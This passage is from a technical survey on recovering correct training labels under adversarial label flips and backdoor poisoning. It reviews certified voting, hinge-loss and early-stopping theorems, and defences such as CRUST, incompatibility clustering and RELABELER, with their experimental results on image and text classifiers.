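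Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove this difficulty by making the SVM's penalty for margin violations very small. Every training example then gets the same weight, whatever the labels are. The SVM becomes a vote in which each training example supports its own label, and the strength of its vote depends on its similarity to the example being classified. For two classes, the adversary's best strategy is to flip the strongest supporters of the winning label first. If that label is ahead by 6 and its strongest supporters contribute 1 each, every flip reduces the lead by 2, and the fourth reverses the prediction. A similar calculation works for regression with a squared loss.

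With regression on CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified test image was certified against 219 label flips when the data was split into ten parts, and 173 when it was split into 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the gain from using fewer parts at up to 26.5%. On MNIST the difference was larger, with 356 flips for 12 parts and 82 for 1,200. These results used strong regularization, which keeps a classifier from following individual labels too closely. With very weak regularization, more parts helped. With the SVMs on CIFAR-10, the number of parts made little difference until there were so many that a single flip could change a base classifier's vote.

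A single SVM trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified accuracy with 1,000 labels (2%) flipped, whereas Levine and Feizi could not certify any test image beyond 500 flips. On MNIST 1/7, a single regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the point where the best vote had dropped to zero.

These comparisons mostly hold the type of base classifier fixed. The median of 219 flips is still below the 392 that Levine and Feizi's deeper networks achieved on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though they get closer to exact as a real network gets wider. The network for CIFAR-10 had a single hidden layer, which worked on features another network had learned without labels.

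### Extra examples with correct labels

Voting helps because classifiers trained on different data tend to make different mistakes. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) shows that an adversary can undermine this without mislabeling any examples. The adversary knows the true rule and the distribution of the data, and sees all N clean training examples. It may then add correctly labeled examples of its choice, but cannot remove or change the clean ones. The learner receives all the examples in random order.

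The proof uses a set of rules in which the true rule always outputs "no" and every other rule outputs "yes" on exactly d of the examples that occur in the clean distribution. The set of possible examples is just large enough that a random training set misses at least d of them about half the time. The adversary finds the missing examples and adds several copies of a special example that identifies them. A base classifier that sees this special example chooses a rule that fits all its training data but is wrong on exactly the missing examples. Most base classifiers then make the same mistakes, so the vote does too. Larsen and colleagues first prove this for a base classifier designed to fail in this way, then extend the result to a base classifier that picks randomly among the rules that fit its training data.

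If each base classifier trains on at least t examples, 2N/t extra examples are enough for the attack. This number is constant for voting methods whose samples contain a fixed share of the dataset. The attack does limited damage, raising the expected error of the best voting methods from the order of d/N to the order of d · log(N/d)/N. For d = 10 and N = 50,000, the logarithm is about 8.5. A learner that picks any single rule fitting all the data cannot have an error above this order, because the true rule always fits and the clean examples all remain. Whether another method can avoid the logarithmic factor is an open question.

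The result is consistent with the certificates for partition voting. With 50,000 examples in 100 parts, the attack needs 200 extra examples, while the certificates guarantee that a unanimous vote stays the same only up to about 50. The theorem also assumes that the learner assigns examples to base classifiers by their position in the shuffled list. If the learner assigns them by content, as Levine and Feizi do, all copies of the special example go to the same part and can change only one vote.

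## When ordinary training ignores wrong labels

A learner can sometimes recover clean labels without voting, by training one model on the observed dataset and replacing every label with the model's prediction. This can work even though the model also learns from the wrong labels, because training combines the influence of many examples, and a wrong label has little effect if most of the examples around it have correct ones. Two theorems formalize this, one for SVMs and one for neural networks.

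### How the hinge loss balances examples

Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, studied the loss that SVMs minimise. Let each example be a vector x of length at most 1, with a label y that is +1 or −1. A linear separator is another vector w, which gives x the sign of the product w·x. Its hinge loss on an example is

max(0, 1 − y w·x).

The loss is zero if the example lies on the side that its label indicates and far enough from the boundary. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to how far the example would have to move to meet this condition. The learner minimizes the total loss on the observed dataset over all vectors w of length at most 1/γ.

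During training with this loss, each example with a positive loss pulls w in the direction yx with strength equal to the length of x, no matter how badly the separator misses the example. Examples with zero loss don't pull. At the minimum, the pulls cancel out, except for any pull that would only make w longer than the limit allows. The SubSVMs proof instead assumed a squared penalty, under which a mislabelled example pulls harder the further it lies on the wrong side.

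### Margin, dense pancakes and sum norm

The first of the three ingredients in Talwar's theorem is a margin, meaning that some separator puts every clean example on the correct side of the boundary and at least γ away from it.

The second is a density condition. Along any direction, each clean example has a value, which is how far it lies on its correct side, or the negative of that distance if it lies on the wrong side. The "pancake" around an example contains all the clean examples whose values are within τ of its own. It is called a pancake because it is a thin slab that is wide in every other direction. The dataset has dense pancakes if, in every direction, all but a small share of the examples have pancakes that contain at least a share ρ of the clean examples. This ρ is Talwar's symbol for density and is unrelated to the error parameter.

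The third ingredient measures how much the wrong labels can reinforce one another. The hereditary sum norm, or HerSumNorm, is the largest length you can get by adding up the vectors yx over any subset of the mislabelled examples. For 500 vectors of length 1, it is 500 if they all point the same way and much smaller if they point in many directions.

Suppose that τ is at most γ/2 and that

(1 − ν)ργn > 2 · HerSumNorm,

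where n is the number of examples. Then the trained separator is right about every example that has a dense pancake and respects the margin. This includes training examples whose labels the adversary has flipped.

The proof assumes that the separator gets such an example wrong and derives a contradiction:

1. The example lies on the wrong side of the trained boundary, so the clean examples in its pancake lie on the wrong side too, or at most τ on the right side. All of them are close enough to have a positive loss, so all of them pull.
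2. Each of them pulls towards the true separator with a strength of at least γ. There are at least (1 − ν)ρn of them, so their total pull is at least (1 − ν)ργn.
3. The other clean examples pull in the same direction or not at all.
4. The wrong labels can pull back with a strength of at most HerSumNorm, which is too little. The pulls therefore don't cancel, and w can't be the minimum.

If w has reached its maximum length, pulls along w don't count in the argument. The neighbours' useful pull then falls from γ to √(γ² − τ²), which is still at least 0.87γ, so the factor of 2 in the inequality is more than the argument needs.

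Talwar states the theorem for clean examples drawn at random, with wrong ones added. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip also removes clean examples from the pancakes, but at most νn of them. If each pancake holds a share ρ of the whole clean dataset, the theorem still holds with (1 − ν)ρ replaced by ρ − ν.

The density condition excludes the earlier datasets on which exact recovery failed. When the three groups on a line have only two points in the middle, a pancake around a middle point may contain just 2% of the data. The left side of the inequality is then about 2γ, and even one flipped label makes the right side larger.

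### Why flipped labels pull weakly

An adversary who can only flip labels has to work with the existing examples. In high dimensions, these examples usually point in very different directions, so their effects on training mostly cancel out.

Suppose each example consists of 10,000 numbers and each class forms a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. The centres of the two clouds lie directly opposite each other, each 0.1 from the boundary, so practically every example respects a margin of γ = 0.05. Suppose also that the dataset is large enough for sampling fluctuations not to matter. Each example has a length of about 1, but its component along any given direction is small. The adversary does best by flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary. With ν = 5%, each flipped example pulls with a strength of about 0.12, and together they pull with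 a strength of 0.006n.

With τ = 0.025, every clean neighbour of a misclassified example exerts an opposing pull of at least 0.043, so there must be fewer than 0.14n such neighbours, or the separator would have moved. The example's pancake therefore held less than 19% of the clean dataset, even if every flipped example came from it. Only examples more than about 3.4 standard deviations from the centre in the relevant direction have pancakes this thin. They make up less than 0.1% of the data, so relabelling with the SVM's predictions would reduce the share of wrong labels from 5% to below 0.1%.

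An error this far below ν is consistent with Blanc's limit of 2ν for fixed classifiers, which relies on a small group of examples on which two possible rules disagree. Under Talwar's conditions, a separator can't misclassify only a small group, because many other clean examples would then lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

The table shows how much each condition contributes. For the same clouds, it lists how many corrupted examples an SVM can tolerate while keeping its error below 1%. The first number leaves out a constant factor.

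| What the learner can rely on | What the adversary can change | Tolerated share |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | examples and labels | about 0.05% |
| Margin and dense pancakes | examples and labels | about 2% |
| Margin and dense pancakes | labels only | about 12% |

The first row is the target error multiplied by the margin. A misclassified group that makes up 1% of the data may have no support from other examples, in which case its pull is only 0.01 × 0.05 × n. An adversary that aligns its examples perfectly can match this with 0.05% of the dataset. Long and Servedio proved that no method that minimises a convex loss can do better than this order in the worst case. With dense pancakes, the neighbours' share of the data replaces the target error. In the last row, the adversary also can no longer align its examples.

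Talwar's general theorem for label flips covers any mixture of a fixed number of log-concave clouds. (A log-concave distribution has a single peak and thin tails, like a Gaussian.) In M dimensions, the margin must be at least a constant times log(1/ε)/√M, where ε is the target error. The SVM then tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels, but that fraction shrinks if the centres of the clouds lie much further from the origin than the margin, because flipping labels in a distant cloud produces strong pulls in the same direction. The guarantee still holds if some clean examples violate the margin, because they can be counted as additional wrong labels.

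The theorem requires somewhat more than M training examples, and Talwar left open whether it extends to SVMs with kernels. It therefore doesn't explain the results of SubSVMs, which used kernels and samples of at most 85 examples. The learner also has to choose γ without seeing the clean data. But the proof uses the pancakes only in the direction of the separator that training finds, so someone with trusted labels could check the density there.

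Experiments with linear classifiers are consistent with some natural resistance to wrong labels, at least when nobody has optimised the attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports that flipping 20% of the MNIST labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by about 7 percentage points, and that of a linear SVM by less. The attacks that Xiao and colleagues designed did far more damage to SVMs, but nothing suggests that their datasets had dense pancakes.

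### A constant rate of one in four billion

When adversaries can also rewrite the examples, the noise rate that Talwar's result tolerates shrinks with the margin. Shen (2025) removed this dependence in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*. The method first gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted examples don't vary too much in any direction. A large group of inserted examples that all point the same way would produce a high variance, so the weights have to limit its influence. The learner then minimises the weighted hinge loss, and the proof again relies on dense pancakes.

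The theorem covers up to 64 equally common log-concave clouds. It guarantees any target error if the adversary corrupts each example with a probability of at most 1/2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. This limit doesn't depend on the margin, the number of dimensions or the target error, but it is very small. A training set of 50,000 examples corrupted at this rate has about a 1 in 86,000 chance of containing any bad examples.

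For 100 dimensions, a target error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem also requires a dataset of about 840 billion examples, of which roughly 195 may be corrupted. Shen made little effort to optimise these numbers and says the limit could be slightly higher, though this approach can't bring it close to one half. The result settles the theoretical question of whether the tolerance has to vanish as the margin or the target error shrinks, but it guarantees practically nothing for a dataset of ordinary size.

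Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, study separators that use only a few of the available features. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of relevant features and only slowly with the total number of features. Their limit on the noise rate is 1/2²⁸, or one in 268 million. They say that choosing constants more carefully would raise it to 1/(2⁹k²) for k clouds, which is about 0.05% for two clouds and still far below every estimate for the safety datasets. Their approach also handles adversaries who only flip labels, using a simpler algorithm.

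### Neural networks learn clusters first

Many clean datasets have no good linear separator. A neural network can represent more complicated rules, but a large one can also memorise every wrong label. Early stopping ends training before this happens. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that a network stopped at the right time can recover all the clean labels if the data form tight clusters.

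In a clusterable dataset, the examples are vectors of length 1 that belong to K clusters of roughly equal size. Every example lies within a small distance of its cluster's centre, and all examples in a cluster have the same clean label. Several clusters can share a label, so the classes need not be linearly separable. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the network has a single output, which the learner rounds to the nearest label.

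Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to reduce the squared error. Suppose a cluster contains 100 emails with the clean label +1, and the adversary has flipped 20 of the labels to −1. The average observed label is then 0.6. Each observed label is this shared average plus a remainder of +0.4 if the label is correct or −1.6 if it is wrong.

Nearly identical emails change the network's weights in nearly the same way. The shared parts therefore add up over all 100 emails, while the remainders almost cancel (80 × 0.4 = 20 × 1.6). The more similar the emails are, the faster the network learns the shared part relative to the remainders. If the inner product of any two emails' gradients is 0.99, where 1 would mean identical, it learns the shared part about 10,000 times as fast. After a short time the network outputs about 0.6 for every email in the cluster.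 The nearest label is +1, so all 100 predictions are right, including those for the 20 flipped emails. The network starts to fit the remainders, and with them the wrong labels, only much later. If the emails in each cluster are identical, the network never fits the wrong labels, so early stopping is unnecessary.

Li and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer and random starting weights. Their theorem has four requirements:

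- **Wrong labels.** In every cluster, the share of wrong labels is at most one eighth of the gap between neighbouring label values.
- **Radius.** The clusters are tight, with a radius of at most a constant times the label gap times λ²/K². Here λ measures how easily the network can tell the cluster centres apart.
- **Width.** The number of hidden units is at least a constant times K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴, where C is the matrix of cluster centres and ‖C‖ its largest singular value. For well-separated centres this is between K² and K⁴.
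- **Stopping time.** Training ends after a constant times ‖C‖²/λ steps, which is at most on the order of K for well-separated centres.

None of these depends on the number of examples. The network then predicts the right label for every training example, and for every new input within the same radius of a centre.

With two classes labelled −1 and +1, the gap between labels is 2 and the tolerated share of wrong labels is 25%. With ten labels evenly spaced from −1 to +1, the gap is 2/9 and the tolerated share falls to 2.8%. The share depends on the gap because wrong labels shift a cluster's average, which has to stay closer to the right label than to any other. A share s of wrong labels can shift the average by up to 2s, and the proof allows for twice that. With two classes, the exact average would stay closer to the right label for any share below 50%.

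Li and colleagues also show that memorising wrong labels moves the network's weights further from their starting values. To give different outputs to two almost identical examples, the weights have to move a distance inversely proportional to the gap between the examples. They therefore suggest penalising distance from the starting weights as an alternative to early stopping.

The limit on wrong labels applies to each cluster separately, so an adversary can do more damage by concentrating the flips in one cluster. With 20 equally large clusters and two classes, an adversary who flips 5% of all labels can reverse an entire cluster, and the network then learns the reversed label as quickly as it would have learned the right one. If the learner knows only the overall corruption fraction, the theorem guarantees recovery up to 1/(4K) for K clusters, or 1.25% for 20. Taking the majority label in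 each cluster would double this to 2.5%, the limit for any method when the clusters' labels are unrelated.

### Early stopping in experiments

Li and colleagues tested early stopping on MNIST by giving random labels to some of the 50,000 training images. After 200 passes through the data, their network of 4.8 million weights had memorised nearly all of these labels, and its predictions matched fewer of the clean labels than they had earlier in training. When they stopped training early, its predictions matched close to 100% of the clean training labels even with half of the images relabelled, a setting where the theorem guarantees nothing. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 45% of the labels were wrong in that case.

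On CIFAR-10 the separation was less clean. With 30% of the labels randomised, images with wrong labels mostly had higher losses than the others when training stopped, but with 50% the two groups overlapped. Li and colleagues also checked whether real images behave like a few clusters. For 10,000 images of airplanes and cars, they calculated how a network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Only 10 to 20 of the response's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest one, so the network can quickly learn only a few patterns that many images share.

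*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports the same two stages on CIFAR-10. At first the network's predictions matched fewer and fewer of the wrong labels, but later they matched all of them. Seeing the turning point requires knowing which labels are wrong, and the formula for the stopping time contains unknown constants, so a learner can't use either to decide when to stop. In practice people stop training when the error on a separate validation set begins to rise, which requires validation labels that the adversary hasn't corrupted.

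Early stopping may not always be necessary. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks became worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper networks made the fewest errors after memorising every car, and early stopping brought no visible benefit. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

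Theory supports this even for some adversaries. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that when an adversary corrupts a constant share of the labels, a two-layer network can fit every training label, right or wrong, and still make as few errors on new examples as any method can guarantee. The proof assumes two well-separated log-concave classes. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (2021) covers a broader range of data but gives a weaker error bound, on the order of the square root of the best linear separator's error. If that separator is wrong on about 1% of the examples, the bound is on the order of 10%.

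A network that has memorised every training label reproduces the observed labels, including the wrong ones, so it cannot recover the clean labels however well it predicts new examples. Relabelling the training data still requires stopping training early or getting each example's prediction from a network that was not trained on that example.

### CRUST: training on representative examples

Instead of stopping early, a learner can try to keep the wrong labels out of training. Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec (2020), in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels*, argue that early stopping works in practice only up to about 20% wrong labels. Their method, CRUST, selects a new subset of the training data at every update:

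1. Group the examples by the class that the network currently predicts.
2. Estimate how differently any two examples in a group would change the network's weights.
3. Select central examples, so that every example in the group has a similar one among those selected. In most experiments CRUST selects half of the dataset.
4. Blend each selected example with a random one from its neighbourhood, averaging both the images and the labels, and train on the results. Examples that represent larger neighbourhoods count for more.

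The method relies on the same idea as the theorem by Li and colleagues. Correctly labelled examples of the same kind change the weights in similar ways and form dense groups. Randomly mislabelled examples are scattered, so few are central.

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that the network classifies all the selected examples correctly if the fraction of wrong labels among them is less than one eighth of the label gap and the subset represents the whole dataset well enough. The theorem doesn't show that the selection will be this clean, so they rely on experiments with randomly flipped labels for that. The table gives the accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images for CRUST and for INCV, which picks out likely clean examples by cross-validation and was the best of the eight competing methods.

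| Random flips | CRUST | INCV |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| 80% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| 40%, class-dependent | 88.8% | 86.0% |

Not all of CRUST's advantage comes from its selection of examples. With 50% of labels flipped, a version that grouped examples by their observed labels and didn't blend them scored 84.9%, about the same as INCV. CRUST had a larger lead on 66,000 web images with naturally occurring label errors, with 72.4% accuracy compared with 65.2% for INCV.

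The size of the subset matters too. When half of the labels were wrong, a subset of 70% of the data had to include many wrong labels, which the network eventually memorised. Subsets of 30% were cleaner but too small to represent the data well. The best size therefore depends on ν, which the learner may not know.

### Flips that form their own cluster

Early stopping and CRUST rely on wrong labels being scattered among correct ones. If an adversary flips the labels of many similar examples, the wrong labels reinforce one another during training, and CRUST may select some of those examples as representatives of their group.

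As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test of early stopping against label flips chosen by an adversary. Worst-case certificates by Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that architecture matters. On a small social network, replacing the usual nonlinear function in a graph network with a linear one made the model considerably more resistant to a single flipped label.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows that ordinary training can fail when the wrong labels are concentrated in one class. The attack relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which changed 0.5% of the roughly 9,600 training labels. The trained classifier then labelled 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attack had flipped only about one truck in six. If the trucks had formed a tight cluster separate from the cars, the correct labels would have outweighed the wrong ones. Presumably many trucks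 sounded enough like cars for a few flips to change how the classifier labelled them.

Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack. Failing to recognise a class that makes up 3% of the data can lower accuracy by at most three percentage points, and here it had no measurable effect, perhaps because the classifier recognised few trucks even before the attack. Monitoring overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training would not have revealed the attack, even with perfectly clean validation labels.

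## Separating clean from corrupted data by how well each part predicts itself

Early stopping and CRUST can fail when wrong labels reinforce one another. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, use this reinforcement to find the corrupted data. If the clean examples follow one rule and the corrupted examples follow another, a classifier trained on some of the clean examples predicts the other clean examples well and the corrupted ones badly. The reverse holds for a classifier trained on some of the corrupted examples. The learner can therefore look for groups in which a classifier trained on one part predicts the rest well, then have the groups vote on which of them are clean. Regularity requires this kind of predictability only in the clean data.

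### Self-expansion error

The learner measures a set's self-expansion error by training a classifier on a random fraction of each observed class, such as a quarter, and counting how often its predictions differ from the observed labels across the whole set. The error is the average of this count over many random draws. Measuring it requires no clean labels.

Let E(S) be the self-expansion error of a set S, and let E(S | T) be the error on S when the training examples come from S and T together. T is incompatible with S if

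E(S) ≤ E(S | T),

which means that mixing in T doesn't help to predict S. Jin and colleagues assume that this holds in both directions for every subset of the clean data and every subset of the corrupted data. They prove that the smallest set with the lowest self-expansion error then contains only clean examples or only corrupted ones.

The proof is short. Let S be a mixed set with a clean part U and a corrupted part V, and let |S| be the number of examples in S. The mistakes on S are the mistakes on U plus the mistakes on V, so

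|S| · E(S) = |U| · E(U | V) + |V| · E(V | U) ≥ |U| · E(U) + |V| · E(V).

E(S) is therefore at least the weighted average of E(U) and E(V), so at least one of the two parts has an error no higher than E(S). Suppose S has 80 clean and 20 corrupted examples, and classifiers trained on the mixture misclassify 5% of the clean examples and 60% of the corrupted ones. Then E(S) is 16%, while E(U) is at most 5%. Since every mixed set contains a smaller unmixed set whose error is no higher, the smallest of the sets with the lowest error can't be mixed. A learner that could find this set, remove it and repeat would end up with groups that are each wholly clean or wholly corrupted.

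This guarantees less than it seems to, because some sets predict themselves trivially. A classifier trained only on emails labelled "spam" labels everything spam, so the set of all such emails has a self-expansion error of zero, no matter how many of the labels are wrong. A single email also has an error of zero, so it is the smallest set with the lowest error, and it is always either clean or corrupted.

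Jin and colleagues add that all the best sets are unmixed if mixing always does some harm in at least one direction. This stronger condition can't hold when some of the emails labelled "spam" are labelled correctly and others aren't, because the emails with that label are then mixed but are still one of the best sets.

### The algorithm and the vote

Finding the best set would mean trying every subset, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation that they call inverse self-paced learning:

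1. Start with all the examples that are not yet in a group.
2. Draw a random quarter of each class from the current selection and train a network on it briefly.
3. Calculate the network's loss on all the available examples, and average it with the losses from earlier rounds.
4. Keep the examples with the lowest loss as the new, smaller selection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the selection reaches a planned size, then set it aside as a group and start again with the rest.

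To avoid trivial groups, the algorithm always keeps some examples from every class. It also fixes the size of the groups, so the theorem does not cover it. On CIFAR-10, each group has about 6,000 images, but most of the attacks in the experiments manipulated only 250 to 1,000. No group could consist entirely of manipulated images, so the algorithm could at best concentrate them in a few groups.

The vote then determines which groups are clean. In the theoretical version, the learner trains a base classifier on each group. A base classifier approves a group if it gets more than half of the group's labels right, and its approval counts as one vote per example it was trained on. The learner keeps every group whose votes exceed half the number of examples in the dataset. This identifies the clean groups if classifiers trained on clean groups approve all the clean groups and reject all the corrupted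 ones.

Separating the groups doesn't require a clean majority, since the proof works just as well with "clean" and "corrupted" swapped. The vote does require one, because the clean groups can outvote the others only if they contain more than half of the examples. With a corrupted majority, the vote could keep the corrupted groups and discard the clean ones.

The vote also needs large, varied groups. A base classifier trained on a single spam email would reject every good email, so the second theorem would fail for the tiny groups that the first allows.

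In the experiments, the base classifiers vote on individual examples instead of groups. Jin and colleagues build the groups three times, which gives 24 base classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 12 for the traffic signs. They keep an example if the most common prediction matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half for its class. On CIFAR-10, they then train a new network on the kept images and add back any removed images whose labels match its predictions.

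This method resembles partition voting, except that the learner uses the labels to divide the data. It tries to group the corrupted examples together, so that hundreds of them might affect only a few votes. Since flipping a label can change the groups themselves, the method has no certificate.

### Experiments with planted triggers

Jin and colleagues tested the method against backdoor attacks, in which an adversary adds a small pattern to some training images so that the trained network misclassifies any image with the pattern. In most scenarios the adversary also mislabels those training images, but in the "clean-label" scenarios the labels stay correct. The researchers counted a defence as successful if adding the pattern made the network misclassify fewer than 1% of test images that it had otherwise classified correctly.

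| Dataset and attack | Share of training images manipulated | Successful defences |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tiny pattern, one class relabelled as another | 0.5–2% | 22 of 24 |
| CIFAR-10, tiny pattern, all other classes relabelled as one | 0.5–2% | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10, tiny pattern, every class relabelled as a different one | 5–20% | 8 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10, larger pattern, one class relabelled as another | 0.5–2% | 12 of 24 |
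| CIFAR-10, altered images with correct labels | 0.5–2% | 41 of 45 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), tiny pattern | up to 1.1% | 17 of 24 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), larger pattern | up to 1.1% | 22 of 24 |

Overall, the defence succeeded in 134 of 165 scenarios, but in 29 of them the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence. Excluding those 29, the defence stopped 105 of 136 attacks, or 77%.

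Accuracy on unmanipulated test images fell from about 93% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 94% on the traffic signs. The defence succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios when the adversary manipulated 5% of the attacked classes, but in only 36 of 55 when the adversary manipulated 20%.

The best earlier defence, activation clustering, succeeded in only five of the 24 scenarios in the first row of the table. It divides the data into two clusters according to the internal activity of a trained network and discards the smaller one. A method that repeatedly drops the examples with the highest loss succeeded in three. Another method, spectral signatures, succeeded in one, but in nine when Jin and colleagues trained the final network for twice as long.

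Many of the failures were almost total. When the adversary mislabelled 20% of all CIFAR-10 images by shifting every class to a different one, the method removed more than 90% of the wrong labels for two of the four shifts, but only about 10% for the other two. For one pair of traffic signs, it removed none of the images with the tiny pattern, whether there were 75, 150 or 300 of them. One would expect voting to produce such extreme results, since the same majority decides the outcome for all similar images.

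An adversary in label recovery can change only the labels, but none of these attacks was limited to that. In the scenarios with wrong labels, the mislabelled images also shared a visible pattern, which makes them easier to recognise as a group.

### When the assumption fails

This method cannot separate corrupted data from clean data when the two agree. In the opening example, when the adversary relabels the emails with 4 and 5 links, one cut-off still fits every label.

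Jin and colleagues checked directly for incompatibility in their CIFAR-10 data. They trained networks on an eighth of the clean images, with and without manipulated ones. For every type of attack, adding the manipulated images on the whole lowered accuracy on the clean ones, with small exceptions in individual scenarios.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) independently tested the method in eight settings in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. In six of them, the defended network was about as accurate on images with the pattern as on images without it. In the other two, the adversary had added the pattern to otherwise ordinary, correctly labelled images. Accuracy on images with the pattern was 82% and 71% in these settings, compared with about 86% on clean images. Correctly labelled images are useful training data even with a pattern on them, so they may be compatible with the rest. These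 two settings have no wrong labels to recover, but they show how the defence weakens when it is doubtful that the corrupted and clean data are incompatible, as the defence assumes.

This method handles wrong labels that follow their own learnable rule much better than early stopping does. With two classes, wrong labels always follow such a rule, because each is the opposite of the right one. A classifier trained only on the corrupted emails would learn to label spam "ok" and good email "spam". The corrupted emails could therefore form a group that predicts itself, and the clean majority could vote it out.

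Part of the clean data may also follow a rule of its own. If newsletters look like advertisements but are not spam, base classifiers trained on other emails will classify them as spam, contradicting their correct labels. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, a planted pattern is indistinguishable from a natural feature. For example, they added realistic hats to photographs of cats, and a network trained on these photographs tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. A method that removes examples fitting badly with the majority will also remove unusual clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the method of Jin and colleagues typically removed about 3,700 correctly labelled images.

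An approximate search may not detect that clean and corrupted data are incompatible. Jin and colleagues construct an attack on a linear separator for which they can prove incompatibility. A random quarter of a large mixed dataset in this construction almost always contains clean and corrupted examples of both classes, and a separator trained on that quarter classifies the whole mixture correctly. The mixture's self-expansion error is therefore practically zero, and keeping the examples with the lowest loss does not reliably separate clean from corrupted data.

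The proof that the algorithm converges doesn't help here because it covers only the case where the network trains on the entire selection each time and fits it as well as possible. In that case, the loss measures how well the network fits its training data, rather than how well one part of the data predicts another.

Using smaller groups made attacks less successful but also reduced accuracy on clean images. In a test on three scenarios without the final readmission step, average attack success was 35% with a single group containing 96% of the data and 8% with groups each containing an eighth, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 87%. The method remained fairly effective against an adversary who knew the algorithm and tried to spread the manipulated images across its groups. It succeeded in 20 of the 24 scenarios with a tiny pattern, compared with 22 before the adversary adapted.

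An adversary who changes only labels can make loss a very poor guide to which labels are corrupted. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied such attacks, which plant a backdoor by flipping 3% of CIFAR-10's labels. They trained a network on all the observed labels and looked for the flipped ones among the images with the highest loss. To catch 90% of the flips, they would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in one case and 29,393 in another. Jin and colleagues train their networks more briefly and on progressively smaller subsets of the data, so their method might do better, but they did not test it on attacks of this kind.

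### Why deleting is easier than relabelling

In one of Jin and colleagues' scenarios, the adversary labelled 250 images of airplanes as birds. The defence removed 227 of these images, along with 3,761 correctly labelled ones. Losing the correctly labelled images lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, but the attack stopped working.

Using the same predictions to relabel the images would have raised the number of wrong labels from 250 to at least 3,784, or from 0.5% to 7.6% of the dataset. The method removes an image when the network's prediction disagrees with its label, so replacing those labels with the predictions would have made the 3,761 correct ones wrong. The 23 wrong labels that the method missed would also have remained.

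With two classes, relabelling reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the changed labels were wrong. Deletion has no such threshold, because deleting a correctly labelled example removes it from the data without creating a new error. With more than two classes, relabelling also requires choosing the right replacement.

Researchers who only want a good classifier can therefore work on the easier task. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026), for example, the adversary may change any labels it chooses, as long as it changes fewer than half, and the defender may select or weight examples but not relabel them.

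Deletion doesn't always succeed either. Dey and Islam got their best results by comparing each label with features from an image network trained without the dataset's labels. Deleting the suspicious images reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% on one pair of classes, but about 24% remained on three harder pairs. They also found that, past a certain point, catching more of the flipped labels hardly weakened the attack.

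### Relabelling from a subset judged clean

Two systems from June 2026 attempt the harder task. Both first pick out a subset of examples whose labels look right, and both come from largely the same group of researchers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, introduced RELABELER, which works in four steps:

1. Accept a label as clean if it matches the majority label among the most similar examples.
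2. Train a classifier on the accepted examples, and accept any other example whose label matches the classifier's prediction. Repeat until no more examples qualify.
3. Train a second model to estimate how likely each true label is to turn into each observed label for a given example.
4. Give each remaining example the label that best explains both its features and its observed label.

The last step multiplies two probabilities for each possible label. Suppose the classifier assigns an email a 60% probability of being spam, but its observed label is "ok". If 5% of such spam is mislabelled "ok" and 95% of such good emails are correctly labelled "ok", the scores are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for "spam" and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for "ok", so the label stays "ok". If 80% of such spam were mislabelled instead, "spam" would score 0.48 and the label would change.

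The second model needs examples of true labels paired with wrong ones, which the learner doesn't have. RELABELER creates them by training a network to imitate the labels of the suspicious examples, then applying it to the accepted ones.

In the main experiments, errors were more likely on some examples than others. The table shows how many labels were still wrong after relabelling and how many of the changed labels were right.

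| Dataset | Errors left from 20% | Errors left from 40% | Changed labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines, 2 classes | 1.7% | 5.9% | 96–98% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 4.0% | 7.5% | 85–91% |
| AG News articles, 4 classes | 6.8% | 14.0% | 77–89% |
| CodeXGLUE program code, 2 classes | 19.9% | 36.4% | 33–53% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 20.3% | 34.5% | 38–46% |

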